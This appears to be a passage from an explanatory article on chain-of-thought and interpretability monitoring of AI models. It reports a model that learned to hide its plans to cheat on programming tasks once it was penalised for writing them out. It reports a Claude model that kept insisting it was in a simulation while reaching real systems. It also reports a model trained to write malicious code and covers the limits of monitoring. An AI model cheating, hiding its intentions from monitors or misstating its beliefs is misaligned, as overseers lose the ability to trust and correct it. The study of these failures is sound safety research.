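Developers could also make a model's written reasoning less informative by trying to improve it. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, found that a model often wrote about its plans to cheat on programming tasks. When they penalised it for writing about these plans, it learned to cheat without mentioning them. This supports OpenAI's policy of not rewarding or penalising written reasoning, though the policy can't help with reasoning that a model never writes down.

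An AI's reasoning can be readable and still misleading. Pierucci and his co-authors describe an Anthropic investigation of cases in which Claude models were told that their cybersecurity tasks were simulations, but reached real systems because of a mistake in the set-up. One model, Claude Mythos 5, repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it wasn't. When Anthropic made the truth clearer, the model didn't reliably stop. Anthropic concluded that people shouldn't infer what Claude believed just from what it wrote. Tests of its internal activity gave weak evidence that in some cases it had been less sure than it claimed. It wrote about familiar ideas in ordinary English, but researchers still couldn't tell exactly why it had acted as it did.

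The J-space might help people monitor a model that stops writing out its reasoning, because it can show words the model doesn't output. In tests on models deliberately trained to misbehave, it showed "secretly" and "trick" in one that wrote malicious code. But Gurnee and his co-authors don't think it is enough on its own. A model might do something harmful so automatically that it never uses the J-space, just as it can continue a Spanish passage without the word "Spanish" in its J-space.

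They also suggest that a language model's reasoning is closely tied to words because the model acts only by producing words, so it is convenient for its internal processes to use the same form. They expect systems with other kinds of output to depend less on language, as people do when they imagine a movement or the layout of a room. Some researchers have already trained language models to pass vectors from one step of reasoning to the next without converting them into words. A vector can carry distinctions that no single word does, and judging such a model only by its final answers would give developers no direct reason to keep those distinctions close to human ones.
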